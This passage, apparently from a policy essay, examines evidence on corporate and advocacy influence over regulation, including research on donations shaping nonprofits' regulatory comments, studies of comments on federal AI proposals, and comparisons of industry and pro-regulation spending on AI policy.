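Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasted Baumgartner and colleagues' findings with those of Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Gilens and Page compared policy outcomes with what different parts of society wanted, and found that affluent people and business groups had far more influence than ordinary citizens. Both findings can be true. If wealthy interests largely decide which questions reach Congress, money might make little difference to who wins a typical fight and still have a large effect on policy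 overall. Sampling only issues that already have lobbyists leaves out the issues that never got that far.

### Corporate gifts and nonprofits' comments

The best quantitative evidence on donations and advocacy concerns federal regulations. Agencies must publish proposed rules and consider public comments before finalising them, which creates a written record that lobbying a legislator doesn't. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) combined nearly a million comments organisations submitted between 2003 and 2016 with the tax records of large companies' foundations. They compared each company-nonprofit pair with itself in other years, so a lasting similarity in outlook could not explain the results.

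In the year after a company donated to a nonprofit, the nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on a rule that the company had also commented on. Their comments also resembled each other more closely than at other times. When both commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the donor's wording than to other companies' wording.

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Nonprofits may change what they say in return for money, or companies may give to nonprofits that already agree with them on a coming rule and need funds to take part. *Hall of Mirrors*, co-author Fisman's summary of the paper, describes a case of the first kind. Florida's branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from a power company and opposed stronger energy efficiency standards. Its director later said that supporting the utilities had been a condition of the money.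 The second explanation is less scandalous, but a regulator who doesn't know about the gift will still overestimate support for the company's view.

These results don't apply directly to AI advocacy, because most of its donors are philanthropies or individuals and the fights have been over statutes. A researcher could still use the same design to check whether Omidyar Network's or NetChoice's grantees moved closer to their funder's positions just after a grant. With only a few grants per group, the result for any one group would be very uncertain.

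### Studies of influence on AI policy

Research on AI policy has so far measured what groups tell officials better than what officials do with it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. They were testing the idea of information capture, in which companies gain control of a decision by supplying more technical material than anyone else can. They used AI models to extract and classify the sources each comment cited.

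Business comments cited less evidence than other comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Every kind of commenter cited its own work, and a few organisations produced more than half of the self-citations. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture AI regulation.

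Companies may still influence regulators in meetings, or by funding the research that others cite. A well-sourced comment can also fail completely. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments in that study came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments to reject them and to protect the rule in court. This also limits what readers can conclude from Bertrand and colleagues' third result, which concerned the agency's discussion of a rule and not the rule itself.

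*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. It groups statements by senators and witnesses into themes and looks for assumptions about technological progress or the public interest that favour the industry. This method could reveal influence that a comparison of bills would miss, because a senator who already sees AI as a race may never need lobbying on a particular clause. But an assumption that a senator shares with a company could have come from many places, and the hearings produced no comprehensive statute where its effects could be traced.

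### Comparing the money

Public Citizen's *$1.1 Billion in Big Tech Political Spending Fuels Attacks* links that spending to attacks on state laws that the group defends. The total is 110 times the $10 million that Omidyar Network put into California, but the two figures measure different things. At least $764.5 million of Public Citizen's total is political giving across the country during the 2024 elections and 2025. The rest includes lobbying on every subject, gifts for President Trump's inauguration and the White House ballroom, and payments to settle lawsuits. Omidyar Network's figure covers one state for about 18 months.

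A fair comparison uses the same activity, place and period on both sides. The table shows how much the answer changes.

| What is compared | Industry side | Advocacy side | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Headline totals | $1.1 billion | $10 million | 110 to 1 |
| Federal lobbying in 2025: Nvidia and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $4.97 million | $310,000 | 16 to 1 |
| AI super PACs in the 2026 elections: for light regulation and for more of it | $27.9 million | $44.4 million | 0.6 to 1 |

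The second row is closer to a like-for-like comparison, although Nvidia also lobbies on chip exports and other matters unrelated to safety laws. The third row is the only one in which both sides report the same kind of spending on the same contests, and the supporters of regulation spent more in those contests.

Official lobbying totals also miss some corporate influence. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that 6.3% of large American companies' charitable giving may be politically motivated, which would equal 35% of what they spend on federal lobbying. Advocates' lobbying totals likewise leave out philanthropic money for research and public education.

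Even a perfect comparison of spending would be a poor measure of effect. Groups spend most when they expect a hard fight, so high spending may be a sign of weakness, and much of each side's spending cancels out the other's. Some of the most useful work also costs little. Mahoney and Baumgartner draw on a theory by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff that lobbying is mainly a subsidy: groups give information and staff time to legislators who already agree with them but are too busy to lead. If that is right, one lawyer who spends a few months helping a willing senator draft a bill may achieve more than a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign.
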